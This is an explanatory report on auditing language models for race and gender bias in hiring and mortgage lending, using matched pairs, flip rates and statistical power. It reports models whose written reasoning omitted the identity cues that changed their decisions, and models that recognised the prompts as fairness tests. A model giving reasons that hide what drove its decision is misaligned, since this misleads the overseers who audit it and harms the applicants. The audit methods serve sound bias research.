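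expected flip rate = average of the two versions' baselines + (difference in approval probability)²

Suppose a model approves Greg Baker's file 60% of the time and Jamal Jones's 80% of the time. Two runs of the same file will then disagree 48% of the time for Baker and 32% of the time for Jones, which gives an average baseline of 40%. The expected flip rate between the two files is that average plus the square of the 0.2 difference in approval rates, or 44%. A tester who repeated only Baker's file would measure a baseline of 48% and could conclude that the name has no effect, even though the directional gap is 20 points. A flip rate no higher than the baseline therefore does not prove that a model ignores names, and testers should repeat both versions and always report the directional gap.

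In the triage audit, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its urgency rating in 12.0% of pairs, and those changes put the woman's version at the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man's. Young and Matthews then removed name, age and gender from both versions, which should leave two identical texts. The ratings still differed in 11.9% of pairs, but the differences now went in each direction equally often. Most of the original flip rate was therefore probably noise, and the effect of gender showed only in the direction of the flips. With Gemini-3-Flash, the same deletion cut the flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, so nearly all of its flips depended on the deleted details. Young and Matthews had decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to chance, a threshold that seems far too low for DeepSeek-V3.1.

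A baseline also has to be run the same way as the matched pairs. Many systems accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, and running both versions on the same seed removes some of the chance differences between them. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked Ministral-3, a small model from Mistral, whether patients should get a strong opioid. When the text was identical but the seed changed, 17.1% of its answers differed. When the patient's stated race or sex changed but the seed stayed the same, 7.6% differed. Comparing those two figures would wrongly suggest that changing the patient made the model more consistent. When both the patient and the seed changed, 18.8% differed, close to the baseline.

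### What temperature zero hides

All the DeepSeek-V3.1 ratings came from runs at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove chance. Repeated runs mostly agree, so the measured baseline rate of changed decisions drops toward zero. But a borderline file is still just as close to refusal, and almost any edit can change the decision.

At temperature zero, the more useful baseline therefore comes from trivial edits, such as the changes to punctuation and synonyms that gave Basu and Chakraborty a baseline of about 5%. They also replaced random words in the same part of the file to check whether any edit there would have had the same effect as the one being tested. For names, a tester can replace one White-sounding name with another. If changing Greg to Todd flips as many decisions as changing Greg to Jamal, the model is sensitive to names, but the flip rate is not evidence that race is the reason.

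Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no disagreement in three of four models that they ran on their own computer, but a model hosted by an outside company still disagreed with itself in 2.3% of comparisons, down from about 10% at temperature 1. Servers process many requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds and rounds numbers, which slightly shifts the word scores.

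If the lender's working system runs at temperature 1, the test should too. A test at zero examines a different decision procedure.

### Cases near the cutoff

Most decisions are stable across repeated runs, and a minority account for nearly all the variation. In a study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, 75 of 96 combinations of patient and decision came out the same in all ten runs. *Beyond Reproducibility*, a 2026 study, found the same pattern in word probabilities, with negligible differences between runs for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant differences for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

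Identity also changes decisions mostly near the cutoff. Suppose the lender approves scores of 70 or more, and the name Jamal Jones lowers an applicant's score by four points. An applicant at 90 drops to 86 and still gets the loan, while one at 72 drops to 68 and doesn't. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, compared two ways of finding the decisions that protected traits had changed in a set of census records. The first used the share of a person's score that came from those traits, ignoring the cutoff. It got 0.265 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second used the number of points by which the traits moved the score. It got 0.963, partly because Barach calculated the shifts and the changed decisions from the same two scores.

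The flip rate therefore depends on the mix of cases. A set full of borderline files is good for finding faults, but its flip rate will be higher than among the lender's ordinary applicants. The tester can report the rate separately for clear and borderline cases, or weight the cases to match the real mix.

### How many pairs are enough

Only flips carry information about the gap, so the number of pairs required depends on how often the model flips. The usual formula, which Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applies to comparisons of two models, works equally well for two versions of a file:

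N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (flip rate − gap²) / gap²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the stated size. With 5% of pairs flipping and a gap of one point, N = 7.85 × (0.05 − 0.0001) / 0.0001, or about 3,900 pairs. About 195 of those pairs would flip, roughly 117 in one direction and 78 in the other. Detecting a gap of half a point requires about 15,700 pairs. If 15% of pairs flip, detecting even a one-point gap requires about 11,800 pairs.

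Ordinary sample-size calculators can give the wrong answer here because many assume two separate groups. Kotawala found that users who take the per-group figure from such a calculator and then adjust it for pairing can end up with half the number they need. In one example, this method gave 515 when the correct answer was 1,028.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but Gao and colleagues' four pairs for each posting are not, because they share a job description. The remedy is to treat the posting as the unit. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their own list, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the gap. They repeated this 2,000 times, and for GPT-3.5-turbo, 95% of the results fell between 1.82 and 2.43 points. As a rule of thumb, if each case supplies m pairs whose results correlate at r, the tester multiplies N by 1 + (m − 1)r. With four pairs per case and a correlation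 of 0.2, this raises the 3,900 pairs to about 6,300.

Rewordings of one file need the same treatment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on measuring changes in models, resamples whole questions for this reason. It cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

Repeated runs are still useful. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a 2025 study, found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does, and averaging over runs reduces that noise. But repeated runs can't make up for a shortage of cases. The first part of the pain audit had only six. In a test that treats the case as the unit, six differences would all point the same way by chance 2 times in 64, so the lowest possible p-value was 3.1%. With seven groups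 of patients to compare, that was too high to be convincing, however many runs each case received. Young and Matthews therefore relied mainly on a second set of 50 cases.

Making many comparisons also increases the chance of false alarms. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so Gao and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0036 for each of their 14 models. Results for two models met the ordinary threshold but not the stricter one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The pain audit applied it to 1,386 comparisons, of which 25 had p-values below 0.05 before the correction and none were significant afterwards. Choosing one main comparison before the test begins avoids much of this problem.

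A result that isn't significant may only mean the test was too small. The lender could decide in advance that a gap of under one point is tolerable, and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. The lender could also plant a known disparity in the data and see whether the analysis detects it. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a difference of 0.50 in their rankings, their method recovered 0.48. When they planted 0.05, it recovered 0.03, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

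### Scores, decisions and rankings

A yes-or-no answer contains less information than a score. If the name Jamal Jones lowers an applicant's score by four points out of 100, every pair of scores can show the drop, but the decision changes only in pairs near the cutoff. *Can AI Judge You?*, a 2026 audit of hiring systems, found that fine-grained scores reflected changes in qualifications more reliably than yes-or-no decisions or coarse grades did. It also cautioned that such scores need calibration before anyone relies on them.

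Scores can also make a problem look smaller than it is. An employer who interviews the top ten candidates cares about their order, and when many candidates have nearly equal scores, losing one point can drop a candidate several places. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System*, a 2026 test of hiring software, adding identity details barely changed the scores but moved candidates several places on average. So the tester should collect scores if the system produces them, and then apply the real cutoff or draw up the real shortlist. If the working system only answers yes or no, a score obtained with a special prompt can help find weak spots but can't replace testing the decision itself.

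### Differences that averages miss

The average gap can be zero even when individual cases differ greatly. Nghiem and colleagues looked for such differences in a two-stage hiring process, where one model summarizes a resume and another judges the summary. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries. Each resume appeared under eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, with nothing else changed. The first three sentences of each summary reported facts, and the fourth assessed how well the candidate suited the job.

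The average tone was nearly the same for all groups. To study the extremes, Nghiem and colleagues ran every prompt twice under the same name and measured how much the fourth sentence changed, for example in how strongly it presented the candidate as someone who takes charge. They set a threshold that only 5% of these repeats exceeded, and counted how often changing the name exceeded it. Name changes exceeded it about as often as repeats did for GPT-4o-mini, and more often for the three open models. In one model's output, a candidate for chief executive had "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. On a scale from 0 to 1 for taking charge, the first sentence scored 0.08 and the second 0.90.

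Two of the four models, GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemma, then acted as judges and rated each candidate's fit for the job from 1 to 10. Some groups scored consistently higher than others when the judges read the resumes. These differences nearly vanished when the judges read only the assessing sentence, but individual ratings became less stable. Someone comparing only group averages would have approved the second arrangement, even though the share of name pairs with opposite outcomes at a pass mark of 6 rose from 5.6% to 8.8% for one judge and from 2.9% to 10.2% for the other.

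In 72 to 88% of the cases where changing the name produced an extreme change in the fourth sentence, repeating the case under a single name did too, so names mostly disturbed cases that were already unstable. As a safeguard, Nghiem and colleagues recommend running each file twice without changes and sending the unstable ones to a person. In their data, this would catch about three-quarters of the extreme cases while flagging about a fifth of all files. It would not catch a penalty that one group receives consistently in every run.

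### Design errors and their traces

A test can show a false gap between groups if it gives them different cases. After Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black-named applicants began to score 0.32 standard deviations below White-named ones. This happened because the schedule that matched names to applications had given the Black names weaker applications. Under the original wording, when every application was rated under every name, the applications that the schedule gave to Black names averaged 2.96 out of 5, and those it gave to White names averaged 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording was −0.01.

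Other errors leave different traces.

| Error | How it shows in the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One odd name stands for a whole group | The gap depends on which name serves as the reference | One model in the pain audit rated other patients 0.13 points above Greg Baker but only 0.01 above Todd Walsh |
| The file contains the answer | The model repeats a number from the file, and differences are exactly or nearly zero | Young and Matthews first included the patient's own pain score, and two of four models copied it every time |
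| One version gets a different prompt | Control pairs that should be identical flip as often as real ones | Bellibatlu and colleagues found extra wording in one set of prompts after 5 of 24 control decisions flipped |
| The order of candidates is not balanced | Whoever comes first does better, whatever the name | First place was worth 0.11 rank positions in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit |
| Unusable answers disappear from one group | Missing answers are more common under some names | The pain audit checked its 70 invalid answers for this and found no pattern |
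| Repeats count as separate cases | The result stops being significant when the tester resamples whole cases | Thirty pairs built from six patients are still six patients |

Showing a model several versions of one file side by side causes a different problem. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models to rank four copies of an application under names from four racial groups, with ties allowed, and the models tied them every time. The models also tied every set in which the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties are not evidence of racial fairness. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of both kinds as tests of fairness or bias. To get informative rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran had to use applications of differing quality and rotate the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and list position.

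## Hiring: what audits with changed names and cues found

Audits of language models in hiring have found different biases. Some found an advantage for White or male applicants, others for Black or female ones, and one found opposite gender gaps in different occupations. The researchers tested models of different ages, gave them different amounts of detail, changed different cues and asked for different kinds of answers. Any of these choices can change the result.

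### Early audits

In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan found that White-associated names were favored in 85.1% of their tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. They tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers rather than answering questions. Similar texts get similar lists, so software can rank resumes by how closely their numbers match those of a job description. As they explain in Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, they were simulating the stage at which software narrows a large pool of applicants to the most suitable. Document length and how often a name appears in ordinary text also affected the rankings, so race and gender may not account for the whole pattern.

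Models that answer in words gave different results in the same year. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) changed only the names and pronouns in real applications for teaching jobs. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the models rated women and people of color above White men. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a bias against men in resume scores.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 resumes with randomly assigned identities. The model scored women higher and Black men lower, with differences of about 1 to 2%. An audit that reported only one gap for race and one for gender would not have shown that Black men in particular received lower scores.

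### Older and newer models

Gao and colleagues used a single prompt to compare 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged the same invented candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs. They also tested 13 of the models for gender, on 48,048 pairs each.

Each gap below is in percentage points, followed by the group the model favored. Gaps in parentheses are not significant after correction for the number of models. Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025.

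| Model | Released | Gap by race | Gap by gender | Flip rate by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 2.12 White | 1.92 men | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | (0.35 Black) | 5.80 women | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 0.61 Black | 1.85 women | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 3.01 Black | 0.84 women | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | (0.16 Black) | 0.53 women | 3.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | (0.37 Black) | (0.03 women) | 8.1% |
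| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | (0.16 Black) | 0.68 women | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 1.04 Black | 2.12 women | 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 0.70 Black | 0.41 women | 4.1% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | (0.40 Black) | not tested | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 1.04 Black | 0.63 women | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | (0.14 Black) | (0.11 men) | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 0.67 Black | (0.18 women) | 2.3% |
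| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 1.60 Black | 0.67 women | 5.9% |

Only the 2023 model clearly favored White names, and only that model clearly favored men. Of the later models, seven of 13 favored Black names, and nine of the 12 tested for gender favored women.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the reversal. In post-training, a developer rewards a model for preferred kinds of answer after the model has learned from a large body of text. They think early models reproduced the preference for White names in that text, later post-training pushed models too far the other way, and the newest models are coming closer to neutral. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini fit this pattern. The other three models from 2026 fit it less well. All three favor Black names, and GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in that direction.

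The evidence about older models comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo, which advanced 91% of candidates, while the other models advanced between 13% and 78%. Its two-point gap means it rejected roughly 10% of Black-named applicants and 8% of White-named ones. The GPT model that An and colleagues tested was also early, since their preprint dates from March 2024, yet it scored women above men. A model's age is therefore not enough to predict which group it will favor.

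In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) also link these gaps to alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. Across 177 occupations, models favored Black and female candidates over otherwise comparable White and male ones, but put disabled candidates at a disadvantage. The result for disabled candidates suggests that post-training did not simply teach models to favor groups that face discrimination.

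Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, compared successive versions of models from four families. Recent versions showed less gender and racial bias, but bias related to a candidate's education persisted. Developers may have corrected mainly the biases that auditors test most often.

### Company details and a "top 10%" rule

The prompts in Gao and colleagues' audit gave the employer's name, the job title, the location and little else about the job. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examined whether models that pass a simple test still pass when the prompt looks more like one an employer would write.

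Researchers changed the names on real information technology resumes and told each model not to discriminate. The instruction had four versions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles, and the researchers averaged the results. Under a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero.

Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11 in favor of Black candidates. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The added text must have caused the change, because the resumes and the instructions against bias stayed the same.

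The gap in interview rates disappeared when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had to reason in writing before answering. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the top-10% test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Across all the settings, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Wherever a gap appeared, it favored Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

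The reason the added text had this effect is less clear. A strict rule may leave more applicants close to the cutoff, which could explain a larger gap but not its direction. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description, such as "people from all backgrounds", were the cause, but the gap stayed about the same size when they deleted them.

The instructions against bias may have contributed to the gaps, since all these prompts included them. They can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues gave no such instruction and still found smaller gaps in the same direction.

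Even the more realistic prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, which an employer's prompt would normally include. Neither the near-zero gaps nor the 12-point gap is therefore a reliable estimate for an employer's own system. An employer can estimate its own gap only by running matched pairs through its own prompt, with the company text and the selection rule in place.

### What the written reasons leave out

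Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed these gaps. In settings where the decisions showed a significant gap, Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review the reasoning. Neither method found any justification that mentioned race or gender.

The researchers then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic trained to reason before answering. In one setting, the model gave interviews to Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than to White and male ones. Its decision flipped on 63 resumes when the race or gender cue changed, and it never acknowledged the cue in its reasoning. Some of those flips may have been noise, which would leave nothing to acknowledge. But noise would not consistently favor the same groups, so the cues must have influenced some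 of the decisions.

Someone who reads one file at a time is unlikely to notice when a name has affected a decision. Suppose a model rejects an applicant for lack of experience with cloud software. The reason is relevant and the resume supports it, but the model might have accepted the same resume under another name. Finding out requires comparing the model's decisions on both versions.

Written reasoning can still change decisions, as when it removed the gap under the easier rule. An employer might therefore require it, but shouldn't treat it as a record of what influenced the model.

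### Interviews, scores and salaries

A model that favors women for interviews may still suggest lower pay for them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned each of 2,484 anonymized resumes into twelve versions, a male and a female one for each of six racial or ethnic groups. The versions kept the candidate's experience and qualifications the same but differed in the name, title and pronouns at the top, a clause about memberships and languages, and a few descriptive phrases. Five models read every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training.

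When Keita and colleagues asked for a salary based on the entire profile, every model gave the male versions more on average, in both roles and all six groups. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the average for the female versions. Telling the models to go by the name alone usually widened the gap, and the senior expert's fairness training did not reliably narrow it.

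Race had no such consistent effect. In the recruiter role, GPT-3.5 gave significantly different salaries in 19 of 30 comparisons between groups, and Llama in none. The cues may partly explain the inconsistency. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group from a full profile, the models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the White versions only 8% of the time.

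The models also recommended jobs for each candidate, and the lists for the male and female versions had few titles in common. This may not be an effect of gender, because in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, two answers to an identical prompt overlapped just as little. The average overlap was 0.52 for repeated prompts and 0.53 for male and female versions, on a scale where 1 means the same five titles.

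OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the Llama and Mistral models are small. The salary results are therefore weak evidence about the largest models in use at the end of 2026.

Keita and colleagues point out that their result does not necessarily contradict Karvonen and Marks's, because a salary and an interview decision are different outputs. They did not test this explanation, and the two studies also used different cues and prompts.

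*Automating Inequality?* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026) gives more direct evidence because the same six models produced both scores and salaries. Across 98 occupations, the average gender gap in scores was close to zero, but the models recommended salaries that were on average 1.6% lower for women, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. These figures appear in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of experts' comments on the study.

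### Names, pronouns and descriptive words

In one of Keita and colleagues' examples, the female version of a resume describes Mrs. Emily Walker as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the male version describes Mr. Ryan Allen as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". An employer might have a legitimate reason to pay a technical lead more, so the salary gap can't be attributed to gender alone.

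To separate the effect of the identity header (name, title and pronouns) from that of the descriptive words, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the resumes and combined each header with each set of words. The table shows the percentage by which the male version of each element raised the salary. Results in parentheses are not significant.

| Model | Role | Male header | Male-coded wording | Both together |
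|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Recruiter | (−0.41) | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek | Recruiter | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama | Recruiter | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | Recruiter | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Senior expert | (−0.19) | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek | Senior expert | (0.45) | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| Llama | Senior expert | 1.99 | 1.68 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | Senior expert | (0.47) | 2.85 | 3.32 |

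Male-coded wording raised the salary in all eight cases, and the male header raised it in four. In those four, the header accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap, though these estimates are rough because they are based on 300 resumes. With GPT-4o-mini, the whole gap came from the wording.

Only the header's effect clearly violates framing invariance. A phrase such as "business leader" may be relevant to pay, and a panel labeling such a pair might well call it agnostic. An auditor who reported the combined gap as the effect of a candidate's name and pronouns would overstate that effect, by a factor of about three when Mistral was the recruiter.

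A model's sensitivity to wording could still harm women. Letters of recommendation tend to describe women as warm and men as assertive, so a model that recommends lower salaries for candidates described as warm can recommend less for women even if it isn't given names.

Removing names from resumes leaves other cues about race in place. Karvonen and Marks added membership in a college's alumni network to anonymized resumes. Howard University and Morehouse College, both historically Black, signaled a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory signaled a White one. When given Meta's company description, the models favored the candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse.

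A college can suggest prestige as well as race, although Karvonen and Marks chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. Their best evidence that race mattered is that the gap shrank when they edited activations using a representation of race taken from unrelated text.

Newer models also respond differently to different cues. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, describes a version of the *Automating Inequality?* experiment that used a name instead of stating gender explicitly. In occupations with a large pay gap, five of the six models still recommended less for women, but GPT 5.4 tended to recommend more. An audit of GPT 5.4 that used only one of these cues would have missed the difference between them.

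### Two candidates in one prompt

Employers may also ask a model to choose between candidates. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two resumes, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Rozado ran each pair twice, swapping the names the second time, so neither gender had stronger resumes overall. Across 30,690 decisions in 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 chose the woman more often than the man. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%.

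The order of the candidates mattered more than gender. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. This preference was significant in 21 of the 22 models, and the exception, Google's gemini-2.0-flash-thinking, tended to choose the second. If software lists applicants alphabetically, an applicant named Adams has an advantage over one named Young that is unrelated to their resumes. An employer can run each comparison in both orders and treat the result as a tie if the choice changes.

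Rozado also replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B". The gender gap disappeared once men and women received each label equally often. But when the men were always Candidate A, the models chose them 52.3% of the time, so even a neutral label had a small effect.

The preference for women nearly vanished when the models rated each resume separately from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.09 standard deviations higher overall, and no individual model showed a significant difference. The same models and resumes produced both results, so the type of question matters. A slight preference can decide a forced choice between two nearly equal candidates, but a model rating them on a ten-point scale may give both an 8.

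Language models wrote the resumes and job descriptions in Rozado's study. The resumes were closely matched, and the gender gap might be smaller where one candidate is clearly stronger. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

### Opposite gaps in different occupations

The near-zero average in *Automating Inequality?* combines gaps in opposite directions. Female candidates scored about 2.7% lower than male ones in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, and higher by about the same amount in occupations where more than 80% are. When the researchers simulated first-round screening in the most male-dominated occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass than men.

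In comments published by SMC España, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School argues that this explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. The average gap depends on which jobs an auditor includes. The same model could show a bias against women in an audit of mostly mechanics and electricians, and a bias against men in an audit of mostly nurses and primary school teachers.

Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) built more than 14,000 artificial resumes for the Mexican labor market and changed only the name and stated gender. Resumes for truck driving jobs scored higher when presented as men's, and resumes for nursing or primary teaching jobs scored higher when presented as women's.

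In Rozado's audit too, the models chose women more often in professions that employ more women, with a correlation of 0.48. But they preferred women to some degree in all 70 professions, including carpentry, where the result wasn't significant. Karvonen and Marks likewise found gaps in favor of women in information technology, where most workers are men. Carrasco Farré's explanation therefore accounts for some of the disagreement between audits about gender, but it doesn't explain why they disagree about race.

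*Automating Inequality?* also examined what happens when applicants use a model to write their resumes. The researchers had the six models write 35,280 resumes, varying the applicant's gender while keeping the other conditions the same. Antipov reports that the women's resumes more often stressed friendliness and a willingness to help colleagues or take on extra duties, qualities that seldom lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a separate program still identified the intended gender 81% of the time.

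In a *Nature* study described by Stanford University (2025), ChatGPT wrote resumes that presented women as younger and less experienced than men, and it rated older men higher, even when it started from the same information.

An applicant can be disadvantaged both when a model writes the resume and when a model scores it. In *Automating Inequality?*, changing the stated gender on a finished document could change its score, and so could the wording the models had chosen. A test that only swaps names on finished resumes measures bias in the scoring but not in the writing.

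Supplying detailed facts about education and experience made the resumes more alike, but the bias in scoring remained. Asking for gender neutrality changed little. Telling the models to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20%, regardless of occupation.

### Which models the audits cover

The newest models in these audits date from late 2025 and early 2026. *Automating Inequality?* tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3, along with the older Llama 3.3 70B. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GLM-5.1. In *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, but only on the occupations it suggested for 24 simulated profiles of Italian graduates. Karvonen and Marks tested no models released after 2025, so their test of company details and strict selection still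 needs repeating on newer ones.

None of these audits covers GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4, and the results for earlier models are too mixed to reliably predict how these would behave. The older results remain relevant to employers who still use older models, which may be cheaper or easier to run on their own computers.

The audits also don't establish how much of the disagreement comes from each difference in design, because no study varied all of them at once. A direct test could take one current model and one set of resumes, for jobs ranging from carpentry to nursing. It would run every matched pair under twelve conditions, with and without company details, with gender signaled by name alone or by a full header, and with separate requests for an interview decision, a score and a salary. If men received higher salaries and women received more interviews with everything else the same, the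 difference would have to come from the question. Running the same conditions on an older model would then show how much the model's generation adds.

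## Lending: identical finances, different race or neighborhood

A mortgage underwriter decides whether to make a loan and on what terms. The decision depends mainly on the applicant's credit score, the debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes to debt payments) and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value). Much of the work is checking applications. Underwriters compare what applicants report about their finances with their bank statements, and check the application against the guidelines of bodies such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (Toles, Lu and colleagues, *MortarBench*, 2026). Some lenders already use language models to help with these checks. Most audits of lending decisions simulate a general-purpose model making the decision itself, which is not yet standard practice.

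Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), US lenders report the mortgage applications they receive. The public records include the applicant's income, the loan amount, both ratios, the home's census tract (a small statistical area) and the lender's decision, but not credit scores. If the lender refused the loan, the record also gives the reasons, chosen from nine standard codes such as "collateral" and "credit history".

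In 2023, lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants for one common type of home purchase loan, as Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report in *Hidden in the Reasons*, citing earlier figures. The applicants' finances differed, so those rates don't measure how much of the gap came from unequal treatment. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that observable risks explain all but 1 to 2 percentage points of the racial gap in denials, and that at least some of the remainder came from risks the researchers couldn't observe directly. An audit with matched pairs avoids this problem because both versions of an application have the same finances.

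### Early audits stated the applicant's race

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) turned 1,000 real HMDA mortgage applications into 6,000 test files. Each application appeared six times, with the applicant labeled Black or White and given a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. To be approved as often as a White applicant, a Black applicant would have needed a credit score about 120 points higher. The approval gap was larger for weaker applicants, at 13.3 percentage points for a score of 654.

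Bowen and colleagues then ran the test on seven more models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All of them suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. Approval results varied more, partly because Meta's two Llama 3 models approved 99 to 100% of the files, so their approval rates could barely differ by race. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave usable answers to nearly all of the requests about White applicants but only 74% of those about Black applicants, so a lender using it would have had to process many Black applicants' files some other way.

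The gaps were smaller when only the applicant's name or city suggested their race. Distinctively Black names lowered GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate by 1.3 percentage points and raised the interest rate by 0.10 points. Moving the applicant from the city with the smallest Black population share in a state to the city with the largest raised the interest rate by 0.06 points but did not significantly affect approvals.

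Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five open models from 2024 on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. When a file gave the applicant's race, age, income, credit score and loan details, every model charged Black applicants more on average, by 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points. When it gave only race and a credit score, one model, Command R, charged them 0.97 points less. So the amount of detail in a file can change both the size and the direction of a gap.

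Cook and Kazinnik also replaced the stated race with a college, either Howard University or Brigham Young University. With the detailed files, the supposed Howard graduates paid 0.01 to 0.16 points more. But nearly all Brigham Young students belong to the Mormon church, so religion could explain part of that difference.

### The same application in two neighborhoods

Lenders don't normally give an underwriting system the applicant's race, but they know where the home is. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether neighborhood information could act as a proxy for race. They began with real applications that lenders had refused in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. Each home was in a tract that was at least half Black, at least half Hispanic or at least 30% Asian.

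For each application, the researchers looked for tracts in the same metropolitan area that were at least 70% White and less than 20% Hispanic. They chose the one whose income, relative to the area's median, was closest to the original tract's, and dropped the application if the difference exceeded 10%. This left 8,373 matched pairs. The two versions of each application had the same income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. Only two lines changed, the tract's relative income and the minority share of its population. For example, one version might list a relative income of 85% and a minority share of 72%, and the other 88% and 14%.

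Four small open models judged both versions under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama trained further on financial text. All ran at temperature zero.

With no instruction about bias, Llama-3.1-8B refused the minority-tract version more often in all 15 combinations of state and group. The largest gap was in New York, where it refused 54.7% of Hispanic-tract versions and 34.0% of White-tract ones. The gap is 20.6 points before rounding, so the decision changed in at least a fifth of those pairs. The finance model had significant gaps in 13 combinations and Qwen in 11.

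Mistral's refusal rates differed significantly in only two combinations, by 1.3 and 2.3 percentage points. Mistral would probably have passed an audit that counted only approvals and refusals.

### Different reasons for the same refusal

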